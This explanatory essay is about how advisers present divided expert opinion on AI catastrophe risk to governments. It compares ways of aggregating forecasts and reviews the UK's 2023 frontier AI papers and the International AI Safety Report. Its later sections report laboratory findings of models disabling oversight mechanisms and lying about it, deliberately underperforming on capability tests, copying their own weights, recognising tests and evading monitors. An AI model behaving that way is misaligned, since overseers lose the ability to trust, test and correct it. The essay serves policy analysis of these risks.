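# Presenting expert disagreement about AI risk to governments without a consensus figure

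## Why there is no single expert figure, and the ways to report without one

The experts who advise governments on artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree widely about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. There is no consensus figure for this risk, meaning one number that an adviser can present as what the experts as a body believe. Officials often want one number, and it would fit easily into a brief beside the figures for floods and pandemics, but advisers have had to report the disagreement in other ways.

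In September 2026, members of the US Congress asked the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton how long they had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he answered at a closed-door briefing, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which drew on a report by NBC News. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had given a calmer picture in June. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median date among the institute's panel of experts was 2050, meaning that half the answers were earlier and half were later.

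Hinton and the panel were answering different questions. Hinton was talking about the time left to put safeguards in place. The panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. A person who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would think it more likely than not only some years after that. Some of the gap is still real disagreement, since Hinton also said that many researchers now expect superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, in "only a few years".

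What officials hear also depends on who is speaking. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three experts for a bipartisan session on 16 September: Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a breach of the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Senator Sanders wanted them to address what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, Common Dreams reported. Three experts speaking about danger are not a representative sample of the field. At a summit in Dublin two months later, EU leaders met Hinton together with Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the AI company Mistral. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes a discussion about both building a European industry and responsible development.

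### Why evidence does not fix the number

Experts cannot estimate the probability of an AI takeover from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because no takeover has happened, and they have no agreed model to use instead. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text of a November lecture in which Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He added that he had neither a quantitative model nor a reference class (a set of similar past cases) from which to derive a probability, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion."

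There is plenty of evidence about what AI systems can do, but it does not settle the disagreement about risk. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share of jobs that AI systems completed acceptably rose in a year from under 2 per cent to around 40 per cent. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both accept that result. They disagree about later steps in the argument, such as whether capable systems will pursue goals of their own and whether anybody could stop them if they did.

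Some of the evidence is also private. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent weeks at the AI company Anthropic reviewing internal data. He said they had reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results. So experts may disagree partly because they have seen different evidence, and an official has no good way to tell how much of the disagreement this explains.

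Experts may also be estimating different things. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover without deaths still counts. Another expert may count only outcomes in which deaths exceed some threshold, and may look ahead to 2100 instead of three years. Two people can therefore give very different numbers even if they expect the same future, and giving the same number doesn't mean they agree about what will happen.

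The probability also depends on what governments do, which complicates giving a government an estimate. Christiano put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could, but he hoped the true figure was much lower because they will not. Infobae adds that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control hard or impossible to regain) at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. One person can sincerely hold all of these views, but a headline has room for only one. Even a sympathetic introduction can omit the conditions. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who presented the lectures, first described the risk as "perhaps as high as 50% if we don't take significant additional precautions", and shortly afterwards spoke of driving it "down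 from 50%", without mentioning that Christiano's coin flip assumed developers would build AI as quickly as they could.

### Six formats

Advisers often get their numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking experts for probabilities. They can also collect numbers from interviews and speeches. Either way, they have to choose one or more formats for reporting them.

The shortest way to report expert opinion is one aggregate number, such as a median or a mean. A range gives the lowest and highest answers, or sometimes the span that holds the middle half of them. A full distribution, usually a chart, shows how all the answers are spread. An adviser can also sort the experts into named camps and describe each camp's shared view and reasons. A summary in words alone ("some experts consider the risk serious, while others think it remote") needs no arithmetic and commits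 nobody to a figure. Scenarios describe several possible futures, with or without probabilities, so that officials can work out what they would do in each, though the set may leave out the future that some of the experts think most likely.

### Ten invented experts

Suppose that ten experts estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century. They have agreed on what counts as a catastrophe, which is already generous. Their answers, in per cent, are:

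0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median lies halfway between the fifth answer and the sixth, at 3.5 per cent. For the mean, add up all ten (158.9) and divide by ten, which gives 15.9 per cent. The geometric mean of odds takes a little longer. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20 per cent becomes 0.25 (1 to 4) and 80 per cent becomes 4 (4 to 1). Multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

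*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*₁₀)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0406

*p* = *O* / (1 + *O*) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 per cent

The mean is therefore about four times as large as the other two, even though all three come from the same expert estimates. An official who multiplies the probability by the expected damage, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, will calculate a benefit from prevention about four times as large with the mean as with either of the others.

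The mean is the right answer for people who think that one of the ten experts has the correct model but have no idea which. However, half of it comes from the one expert who said 80 per cent, and differences among the sceptics' low estimates barely affect it. If the most sceptical expert moved from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, the mean would fall only from 15.89 to 15.88 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.9 to 2.5 per cent. The geometric mean is sensitive to confident answers at both ends, which is useful if those experts have good grounds for their confidence but misleading if they are overconfident.

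*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) adds a theoretical argument for geometric pooling. An ideal reasoner would treat other people's opinions as evidence and update on them by Bayes' rule, and averaging is a shortcut. If everyone starts from the same probabilities (a common prior), then under standard assumptions the arithmetic mean cannot reproduce the result of that updating except in trivial cases. The paper proves that geometric pooling can, under certain assumptions. For a yes-or-no event, geometric pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. That method has also tended to be more accurate than the mean or the median on forecasting questions with known outcomes, although the weight given to each forecaster seems to matter more than the choice of formula. The test cannot be repeated for AI catastrophe because there are no known outcomes.

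No single extreme answer can move the median far, but the median also barely reflects how worried the most worried experts are. If the four highest answers were each 6 per cent instead, the median would still be 3.5, but the mean would drop to 3.3 and nobody on the panel would put the risk above 6. A minister would probably want to know about that difference, but could not see it from the median alone.

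An adviser could also skip the averages and report how many experts gave estimates above or below a given level. The adviser could truthfully say either that four in ten experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more, or that six in ten put it at 5 per cent or less. The range, 0.1 to 80 per cent, depends only on the two people who gave the lowest and highest estimates, and adding more experts can widen it but not narrow it.

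Dividing the experts into two camps is hard to justify from their numbers alone. The lower five answers have a median of 0.5 per cent and the upper five a median of 20 per cent, forty times higher, but there is no clear break between the halves. Most answers are about double the one before, and the step from 2 to 5 per cent is proportionally no larger than the step from 0.1 to 0.3. The split would mean something only if the halves also had different reasons; otherwise the adviser is just labelling two parts of a continuous spread. For example, the lower five might expect engineers to catch dangerous faults one at a time, while the upper five might expect automated research to move too fast for engineers to keep up. The brief could then name a crux, a question whose answer would change the minds of people who now disagree.

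| What the adviser reports | The line in the brief | What a minister might take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle estimate is 3.5 per cent | A small risk, one of many |
| Mean | The average estimate is 16 per cent | About one chance in six, so act now |
| Geometric mean of odds | The pooled estimate is 4 per cent | Much the same as the median |
| Share above a threshold | Four in ten experts say at least 10 per cent | A large minority is alarmed |
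| Range | Estimates run from 0.1 to 80 per cent | The experts do not know |
| Full distribution | A chart with all ten answers | Wide disagreement, with no obvious middle |
| Two camps | One group centres on 0.5 per cent, the other on 20 | Find out why they differ |

Every line in the middle column is accurate, but an adviser who wanted a particular decision could strongly influence it by choosing which row to report.

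### Likelihood, confidence and words

Many official documents express probabilities in words, whereas the ten experts gave percentages. "A real possibility" may mean 5 per cent to the writer and 40 to the reader. A verbal probability scale addresses this by assigning each word a range of probabilities. For example, an invented scale might define "remote" as below 5 per cent, "unlikely" as 5 to 30, "possible" as 30 to 60, and "likely" as anything higher. The median of the ten answers is then "remote" and the mean is "unlikely", so the word depends on which average is used, and the reader can't tell which one it was. The scale is also coarse at low probabilities, which matter most here. The experts who said 0.1 and 2 per cent would both be reported as "remote", yet a government might well act on a 1 in 50 chance of an event this serious and not on a 1 in 1,000 chance.

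A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. In a country with no opinion polls, a forecaster might also give the government a 50 per cent chance of losing the next election, but with very low confidence, and one decent poll could move that estimate to 20 or 80. Christiano distinguished between the two in November when he said that his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen in two months from 50 per cent to about two thirds, based on what Infobae reports as low-confidence data. Readers can easily confuse the two, and on a quick reading may take "low confidence that the risk is high" to mean "the risk is low".

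Disagreement between experts is different from each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two in experts' forecasts about AI and found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation. A chart of the ten answers above shows only the disagreement. To show the uncertainty as well, the adviser would have to ask every expert for a range as well as a number. The expert who said 2 per cent might say that 0.2 or 10 would not be surprising. The expert who said 20 might then be much closer to that colleague than the chart suggests, or might insist on 20 and nothing lower, in which case the minister needs to hear the argument.

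## The UK government's frontier AI papers of October 2023

In the last week of October 2023, the UK government published three papers on the risks of AI. It was hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and wanted the governments, companies and academics attending to start from a shared account of the risks. None of the papers gives a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Officials described the disagreement in words, and used the phrase "many experts" for both sides of the question of losing control of AI.

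### Who wrote and reviewed the papers

The main document, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, discusses the most capable general-purpose AI models. The PDF edition, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", which states its recommendation. The paper names no author, but officials thanked a panel of eight reviewers. Two of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were already warning that people might lose control of AI. Two others were more sceptical of that emphasis: Sara Hooker, who then ran a research lab at the AI company Cohere, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

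According to the acknowledgements, the panel "only provided comments for consideration", and the paper represents neither their views nor government policy. The government did not print the comments, so readers can't tell what Narayanan objected to, if anything, or whether officials changed the text in response. Someone who skims the list of names could still assume that Christiano and Narayanan both approved the text.

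The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Its staff reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The acknowledgements name 50 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Seven of the 50 worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Contributors gave advice, attended workshops or commented on drafts. GO-Science said the paper did not necessarily reflect their views.

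The security paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, names no authors or reviewers. Its drafters drew on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, and wrote in a single voice ("We assess that..."). They expressed likelihood using the probability yardstick, British intelligence analysts' scale of verbal probabilities. For example, they thought generative AI "unlikely" (a 25 to 35 per cent chance) to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, and open-source models "highly unlikely" (10 to 20 per cent) to overtake the leading commercial ones by then.

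The paper could be this definite partly because its questions were narrower. It looks only as far as 2025 and leaves out military uses, on the grounds that progress is fast and nobody agrees on how to measure it. It makes firm judgements about fraud and cyber-attacks but doesn't discuss loss of control. The only expert disagreement it mentions is over whether generative AI is a stepping stone to AGI.

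### "Many experts" on each side

In its chapter on loss of control, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* describes the likelihood as controversial, "with many experts thinking the likelihood is very low", but adds that many experts consider loss of control "a real possibility" that could be permanent and catastrophic. The chapter ends by calling loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

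Officials didn't count the worried experts or the sceptics, and the size of each group seems to change from page to page. In the chapter summary, only "some experts" are concerned about AI systems that seek influence. In the introduction, "some experts" are the sceptics, and in the conclusion "some" people think loss of control very unlikely. A minister who read only the introduction and conclusion would take the sceptics for a minority, while one who read only the chapter summary might think the same of the worried experts. The inconsistency was probably unintentional, but officials had no numbers to check the wording against.

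The two views are also compatible, since an expert who puts the probability at 2 per cent could reasonably call it both very low and a real possibility. A minister therefore can't tell from the two sentences whether the experts disagree, or by how much.

In Annex A, GO-Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, meaning human extinction or the collapse of society. It then added, "However, many experts see this as highly unlikely." Here "However" introduces the sceptics, rather than the worried experts as in the discussion paper. Readers often take what follows a "however" as the writer's own leaning, so the two papers seem to favour opposite sides.

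GO-Science's two sentences are also lopsided, because one is about evidence and the other is about experts. Plenty of far-fetched dangers can't be ruled out on the evidence either, and the sentence about evidence doesn't report that any expert thinks this threat likely. In the body of the paper, the worried experts appear only indirectly, through "calls" for governments to treat the risk as a global priority. The next paragraph describes two sceptical groups, "many experts" who consider the likelihood very low and "others" who doubt that anyone can test hypothetical scenarios and who fear a distraction from more certain risks.

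The yardstick makes the wording still harder to interpret. GO-Science printed it at the end of Annex A without explaining which sentences it applied to. If it applied to "highly unlikely", many of the sceptical experts put the chance of extinction or social collapse at 10 to 20 per cent, which would alarm most ministers. GO-Science probably meant something much lower, since the same view is later worded as "very low likelihood". The yardstick's lowest band is a "remote chance" of 0 to 5 per cent. The discussion paper has no yardstick, but its phrase "real possibility" is similar to the yardstick's "realistic possibility", which means 40 to 50 per cent. An official who read all three papers could easily conclude that many experts thought loss of control about as likely as not.

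### What the footnotes cite

The footnotes ought to show who the many experts are.

| Claim | What officials cited for it |
|---|---|
| Many experts think loss of control very unlikely, and some think the subject distracts from present harms (discussion paper, note 248) | One opinion article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna |
| Many experts think it a real possibility (note 249) | Hinton and Bengio by name, and a public statement signed by AI company heads and over 100 AI professors |
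| Some researchers doubt that anyone can assess such scenarios (note 271) | The same opinion article |
| Others think AI systems will reduce human control by default on the current path (note 272) | One article about the computer scientist Stuart Russell |
| Many experts see an existential threat as highly unlikely (Annex A) | Nothing |

Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, published "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" in *Scientific American*. It is a reasonable source for the view that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but an article by two people can't show that many experts hold that view. Officials also used it to support two claims that don't fit together easily: that loss of control is very unlikely, and that nobody can assess such scenarios. The second claim is a reason not to make estimates like the first. A government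 might respond to the first by spending its money elsewhere and to the second by paying for better ways to test AI systems.

The same article also seems to be the source for Annex A's remark about distraction. The note numbering there has slipped, so the note on that sentence leads to an overview of catastrophic AI risks, which fits the next passage. The entry just before that overview in the reference list is Bender and Hanna's article. If that is the intended source, the government's account of the sceptics in both papers depends very heavily on one magazine article.

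The evidence for the worried side is better, since a reader can look up the names and count the signatures, but it doesn't quite support the sentence. The statement the professors signed reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It contains no probability and doesn't mention loss of control. A professor could have signed it out of concern about engineered pandemics, or because a 1 per cent chance of extinction seemed enough to justify making it a priority. Some signatories may therefore also be among the "many experts" who think loss of control very unlikely.

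This imbalance arose partly because the worried experts had organised a statement, while there was no matching list of people who thought the risk negligible. Still, officials could have cited more than one article. Annex A's references include an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and a collection of expert reactions to the extinction statement from the Science Media Centre. Citing these would at least have given readers more names to check.

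The discussion paper also gives much less space to the sceptics' reasons. Officials said in the introduction that they would concentrate on the evidence for risks, and the chapter sets out the worried experts' argument step by step. In this argument, an AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control, which might come from a malicious user or from goals its developers never intended. It would also need the ability to do so despite countermeasures, perhaps by manipulating people, breaking into computers or copying itself. The chapter notes only briefly that some sceptics doubt AI will ever have these abilities, and that others think general AI agents would be easy to control if they did exist. Officials gave no argument for either view, so a minister could not learn from the chapter why the sceptics disagree.

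### When experts expect AGI

The best-documented expert opinion in the discussion paper is about timing. Officials reported that in some surveys of machine learning researchers the median respondent saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. A footnote identifies three surveys, including one by the research group AI Impacts, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of 20, 20 and 17 per cent. According to the footnote, checks on the two surveys with the higher response rates found no significant signs of bias in who replied, though they could have missed differences they did not measure. Including these details is good practice, but readers of the main text learn only that the surveys "have been critiqued".

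In the next paragraph, officials wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years and don't agree that it is a concern. They cited a survey of researchers in natural language processing and an opinion article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. It is unclear who the "other" researchers are, because a median describes a whole group of respondents, not one camp within it. The two findings about timing may not conflict, since a researcher who sees an 11 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035 might well not expect it by 2043.

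Annex A draws on some of the same surveys but reports a different probability. GO-Science wrote that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 by which human-level AI would be 50 per cent likely. The earliest of these dates is seventeen years away, while the date in the discussion paper is only twelve years away because it is for a 10 per cent chance. Neither paper misreports the surveys.

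GO-Science also reported that the people it had spoken to gave estimates for the arrival of AGI ranging "from 2025 to 2070 to never". It explained in a note that this was not a large survey and that it did not claim a representative sample. The range shows how widely the experts disagreed, but not where most of their answers fell. An average date can't be calculated when some answers are "never", but a median can if each person gives one answer, because "never" goes at the end of the list. GO-Science added that several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years, and that other experts didn't think it possible at all.

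In Annex A, GO-Science also pointed out that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investment and users. It judged these incentives "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Independent experts generally could not inspect the companies' systems. A minister needs to know this, and the discussion paper would have been better with a similar warning. Its footnote on loss of control cites the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of concerned experts without mentioning their interests. It is harder to tell which way those interests pushed them, since a warning of extinction can advertise a product's power but can also invite regulation.

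### Annex A's alternatives to a number

GO-Science said it didn't rely more on numbers because quantitative forecasting was "a limited tool". It wrote that forecasters have to make assumptions about the future and can leave out important factors. They often draw on a narrow pool of expertise, and they have often overestimated or underestimated technological progress. An AI forecast might not account for what several systems can do in combination, for new laws, or for whether the public accepts the technology. GO-Science thought forecasts worked better alongside qualitative insight, and it criticised surveys of experts for small samples, poor design and questions too different to compare.

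These are fair criticisms, but most of them apply equally to a forecast in words. An expert who calls an existential threat "highly unlikely" is also making assumptions about laws and about how AI systems will combine, but the wording makes them harder to see. GO-Science also left out the results of forecasts it cited. Its reference list includes "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", which the text cites only as an example of forecasting in general. Readers would have to check the references to learn that anyone had published such a low figure.

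Annex A does better on the route from current AI to AGI, where it describes something close to named camps. Some experts thought that more computing power, data and money would keep producing breakthroughs with existing designs. Others thought that this approach must run into limits, and that progress at the same pace would need new model designs and algorithms as well as better hardware. GO-Science noted that some views fell in between. It then listed what could make the current approach falter: a shortage of computing power or good training data, a plateau in gains from larger models, or weak demand. Officials could check over the following years whether any of these had happened. GO-Science didn't report how many experts held each view, but a reader can see what they disagreed about and what evidence would help settle it.

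Annex A does not set out two such camps on existential risk, though it contains some of the material for doing so. GO-Science wrote that an AI system would have to gain control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and then defeat attempts to stop it. Experts disagreed about whether developers could build reliable ways to shut such a system down, and GO-Science traced this to something close to a crux, the question of whether AI models would come to want to avoid shutdown. The experts broadly agreed on which abilities would be most dangerous: acting autonomously, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, recognising when a test is under way, and self-improvement. A minister could have used that agreement to decide what to monitor without waiting for the experts to agree on a probability. But the only part of this that the summary includes beside "many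 experts see this as highly unlikely" is a sentence on what a system would have to do to pose the threat.

GO-Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, with help from more than 30 experts. It chose five uncertainties (how capable AI is, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and relations between countries) and looked for combinations that could plausibly occur.

In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers build autonomous agents that sometimes hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks. "AI disrupts the workforce" describes fairly narrow systems that work well and a public backlash over lost jobs. "AI 'Wild West'" has many moderately capable systems and more fraud and impersonation than the authorities can handle. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches a system it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but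 it recognises the tests, so evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding something. In "AI disappoints", progress stalls and investors turn to fusion and quantum computing.

GO-Science used transparency rules as an example of how to test a policy against the scenarios. Such rules would achieve much less in a scenario with little international cooperation, because they would apply in only a few countries. A government that favours them would then know that it also has to work on cooperation.

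The five scenarios have no probabilities, and "AI disappoints" gets about as much space as "Advanced AI on a knife edge". The knife-edge story also stops in 2030, before anyone finds out whether the system is safe, so none of them shows people permanently losing control of AI. GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign future and assumed no new government intervention, because it wanted to test what policy could do. That is sensible for an exercise with policymakers, but an optimistic expert would not find the future they expected in the set. The fuller version, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*, acknowledges that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios "swiftly" for the summit and might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

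### How readers took the papers

When the papers came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to be "honest with people about the risks from these technologies", according to the UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Some of the coverage reported only one side of the papers' carefully paired sentences. DailyAI's *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios* (2023) put doomsday in its headline, although none of GO-Science's five scenarios ends that way. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* led with a danger that the security paper had stated definitely. An editor who needs a short headline will find such a danger much easier to use than a disagreement between two groups of unknown size.

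A post on the forum site GreaterWrong, *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*, called the discussion paper a pretty good primer on AI risk, though the person posting had not read all of it. The post described the review panel as "including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano". Both of these reviewers, out of eight, had warned about loss of control, and the post did not mention Narayanan or Hooker. The law firm Wiggin, by contrast, told its clients that experts disagreed in several places about the size of the risk, so the main message was the need for more research. Coverage in four small outlets shows that a summary could easily lose the papers' balance, though it can't show how the public or ministers understood them.

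The government had a reasonable defence for the vague wording. The summit brought together governments, AI companies, academics and civil society, many of whom would have rejected a paper that took sides on loss of control. Officials also avoided committing the government to a position. They described the discussion paper as the start of a conversation, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), published after the first day's discussions, carried a similar notice that they were not a statement of policy. The discussion paper recommended more research "regardless of likelihood", and officials were right that they did not need a number for this, because research is worth paying for whether the chance of losing control is 1 per cent or 50.

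That defence is weaker for measures that cost more than research. The possible measures in Annex A include compulsory reports on the training of large models and compulsory safety assessments. A government that thinks the risk is 1 per cent might want a much lighter version of these than one that thinks it is 50 per cent, and being told that "many experts" hold each view would not help it choose. A tally of GO-Science's contributors would have depended partly on whom it had invited, including the seven from one company. But officials could have given each side's reasons without counting anyone. GO-Science had already done this for the argument about scaling, in a few lines that people on either side could probably have accepted.

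## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 also commissioned a longer scientific report on AI safety, with contributors from many countries. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, on 3 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who had also reviewed the UK's discussion paper, chaired all three. The 2026 edition has about 150 pages, excluding references, and its chapter on loss of control describes the experts' disagreement in words, without giving a probability.

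### Who decides what goes in

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, led by Bengio, the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and the heads of the chapters. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to three groups of reviewers: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Bengio has final responsibility for the text.

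Governments choose some of the reviewers but don't approve the wording, whereas they go through the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The advisory panel gives "technical feedback only", and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) also states this limit. Some of the panel's members work for governments. For the January 2025 edition, they included Canada's chief science advisor, France's national coordinator for AI and an official from the European AI Office. Writers may find it awkward to reject comments from such officials, but they are free to do so.

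Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 29 countries that each nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition, along with the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The United States, where most of the leading models are developed, is not on the list.

Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that it highlighted both consensus and disagreement among experts. The UK government said the report deliberately included different views and marked areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". Computer Weekly headlined its article *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

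It is easier to report that experts in general disagree than to record dissent among the contributors. The 2026 edition describes its procedure but doesn't explain what happens if the writers keep a passage that a panel member objects to, and its table of contents has no section for dissenting statements. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. Since none of them has formally agreed to the text, none needs to dissent formally. The introduction states that contributors "differ on some points" but doesn't list them. The only belief it attributes to all contributors is that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

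Some contributors publicly disagree with each other. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and one of its writers, Sayash Kapoor, regularly co-writes with Narayanan. Sceptics therefore had a chance to comment, but the report does not record whether Hinton or Narayanan was satisfied with the chapter on loss of control, so an official who wanted to know would have to ask them.

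### Loss of control: from three views to two

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* distinguished three views of loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it unlikely but severe enough that governments should consider it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 kept the three views but changed the likelihood in the third from "low" to "modest". The change doesn't show whether expert opinion had shifted or only the wording.

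In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described only two views. Some experts find loss of control implausible, and others think it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention because the consequences could be severe. The second description fits an expert who puts the probability at 2 per cent as well as one who puts it at 60. An official who read only the 2026 edition could easily miss that some experts expected people to lose control of AI, which the earlier editions had reported.

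The executive summary leaves out the disagreement about loss of control. According to its entry on the subject, current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. A few lines later, the entry on jobs describes the disagreement among economists and what each side expects. Many officials will read only the summary, so they would not learn that experts are also divided about losing control of AI.

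The chapter is better sourced than the UK papers. It cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible, whereas the UK's account of the sceptics relies on a single magazine article. The chapter doesn't count the experts on either side or name any living ones in the text. The only people it names are the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, as early voices of concern.

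Some sceptics in the report argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others argue that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The monitoring argument depends on someone building and funding good monitoring, so a minister who found it convincing might fund much the same work as one who was worried about the risk.

The chapter traces the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold before people lost control. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as hiding their behaviour from overseers and carrying out long plans. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because somebody told them to or because training had given them goals their developers did not intend. And people would have to deploy them where they had enough access to do serious damage, for example in energy grids or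 cloud computing. These conditions are close to cruxes, and an official could usefully ask any expert which of the three they doubt. The chapter doesn't cover how opinion divides on each one.

The chapter covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight. It excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer govern the outcome. An expert who worries mainly about passive loss of control would therefore be hard to place in either camp.

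### What the new experiments changed

By 2026 there was much more evidence about the first condition. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Models still could not reliably complete other steps towards copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

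Bengio and colleagues concluded that models did not show these behaviours consistently outside the laboratory, and that when they did, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. They also judged that no system could yet operate on its own long enough to pose the risk. They used research published before December 2025, so "current systems" means the models of that year.

Both camps can accept these results. A worried expert would point out that models had shown early forms of behaviour that people had only predicted. A sceptic could answer that the researchers had set up the temptation, sometimes with very leading instructions, and had detected what the models did. The chapter reports the experiments under "Updates" but doesn't say whether they changed the mind of any expert on either side. Knowing this would have helped officials judge which kinds of evidence change experts' minds.

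The finding that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested bears directly on the sceptics' argument from monitoring. The written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, for example, included speculation that a task was a test of its behaviour. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them and still be dangerous in use. Researchers have reduced such behaviour without eliminating it, and when they penalise it, some models learn to produce outputs that the monitor does not detect. More testing therefore does not necessarily produce better evidence, which makes the disagreement harder to settle.

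### Jobs and biological weapons

Disagreement should be easier to report where data exist, and the passage on jobs is partly clearer for that reason. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no relationship between occupations' exposure to AI and changes in overall employment. Other researchers found that employment in exposed occupations had fallen among younger Americans but had held steady or risen among older ones. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had declined by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. These findings are compatible, because a fairly small group can lose work without much effect on total national employment.

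The data are less conclusive about the future. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people can, and whether new kinds of work will appear. They also cite how fast capabilities improve and how fast firms adopt them. Officials can see from these factors what to watch, but the report gives no count of the economists on each side, or of the experts on each side of the debate about loss of control.

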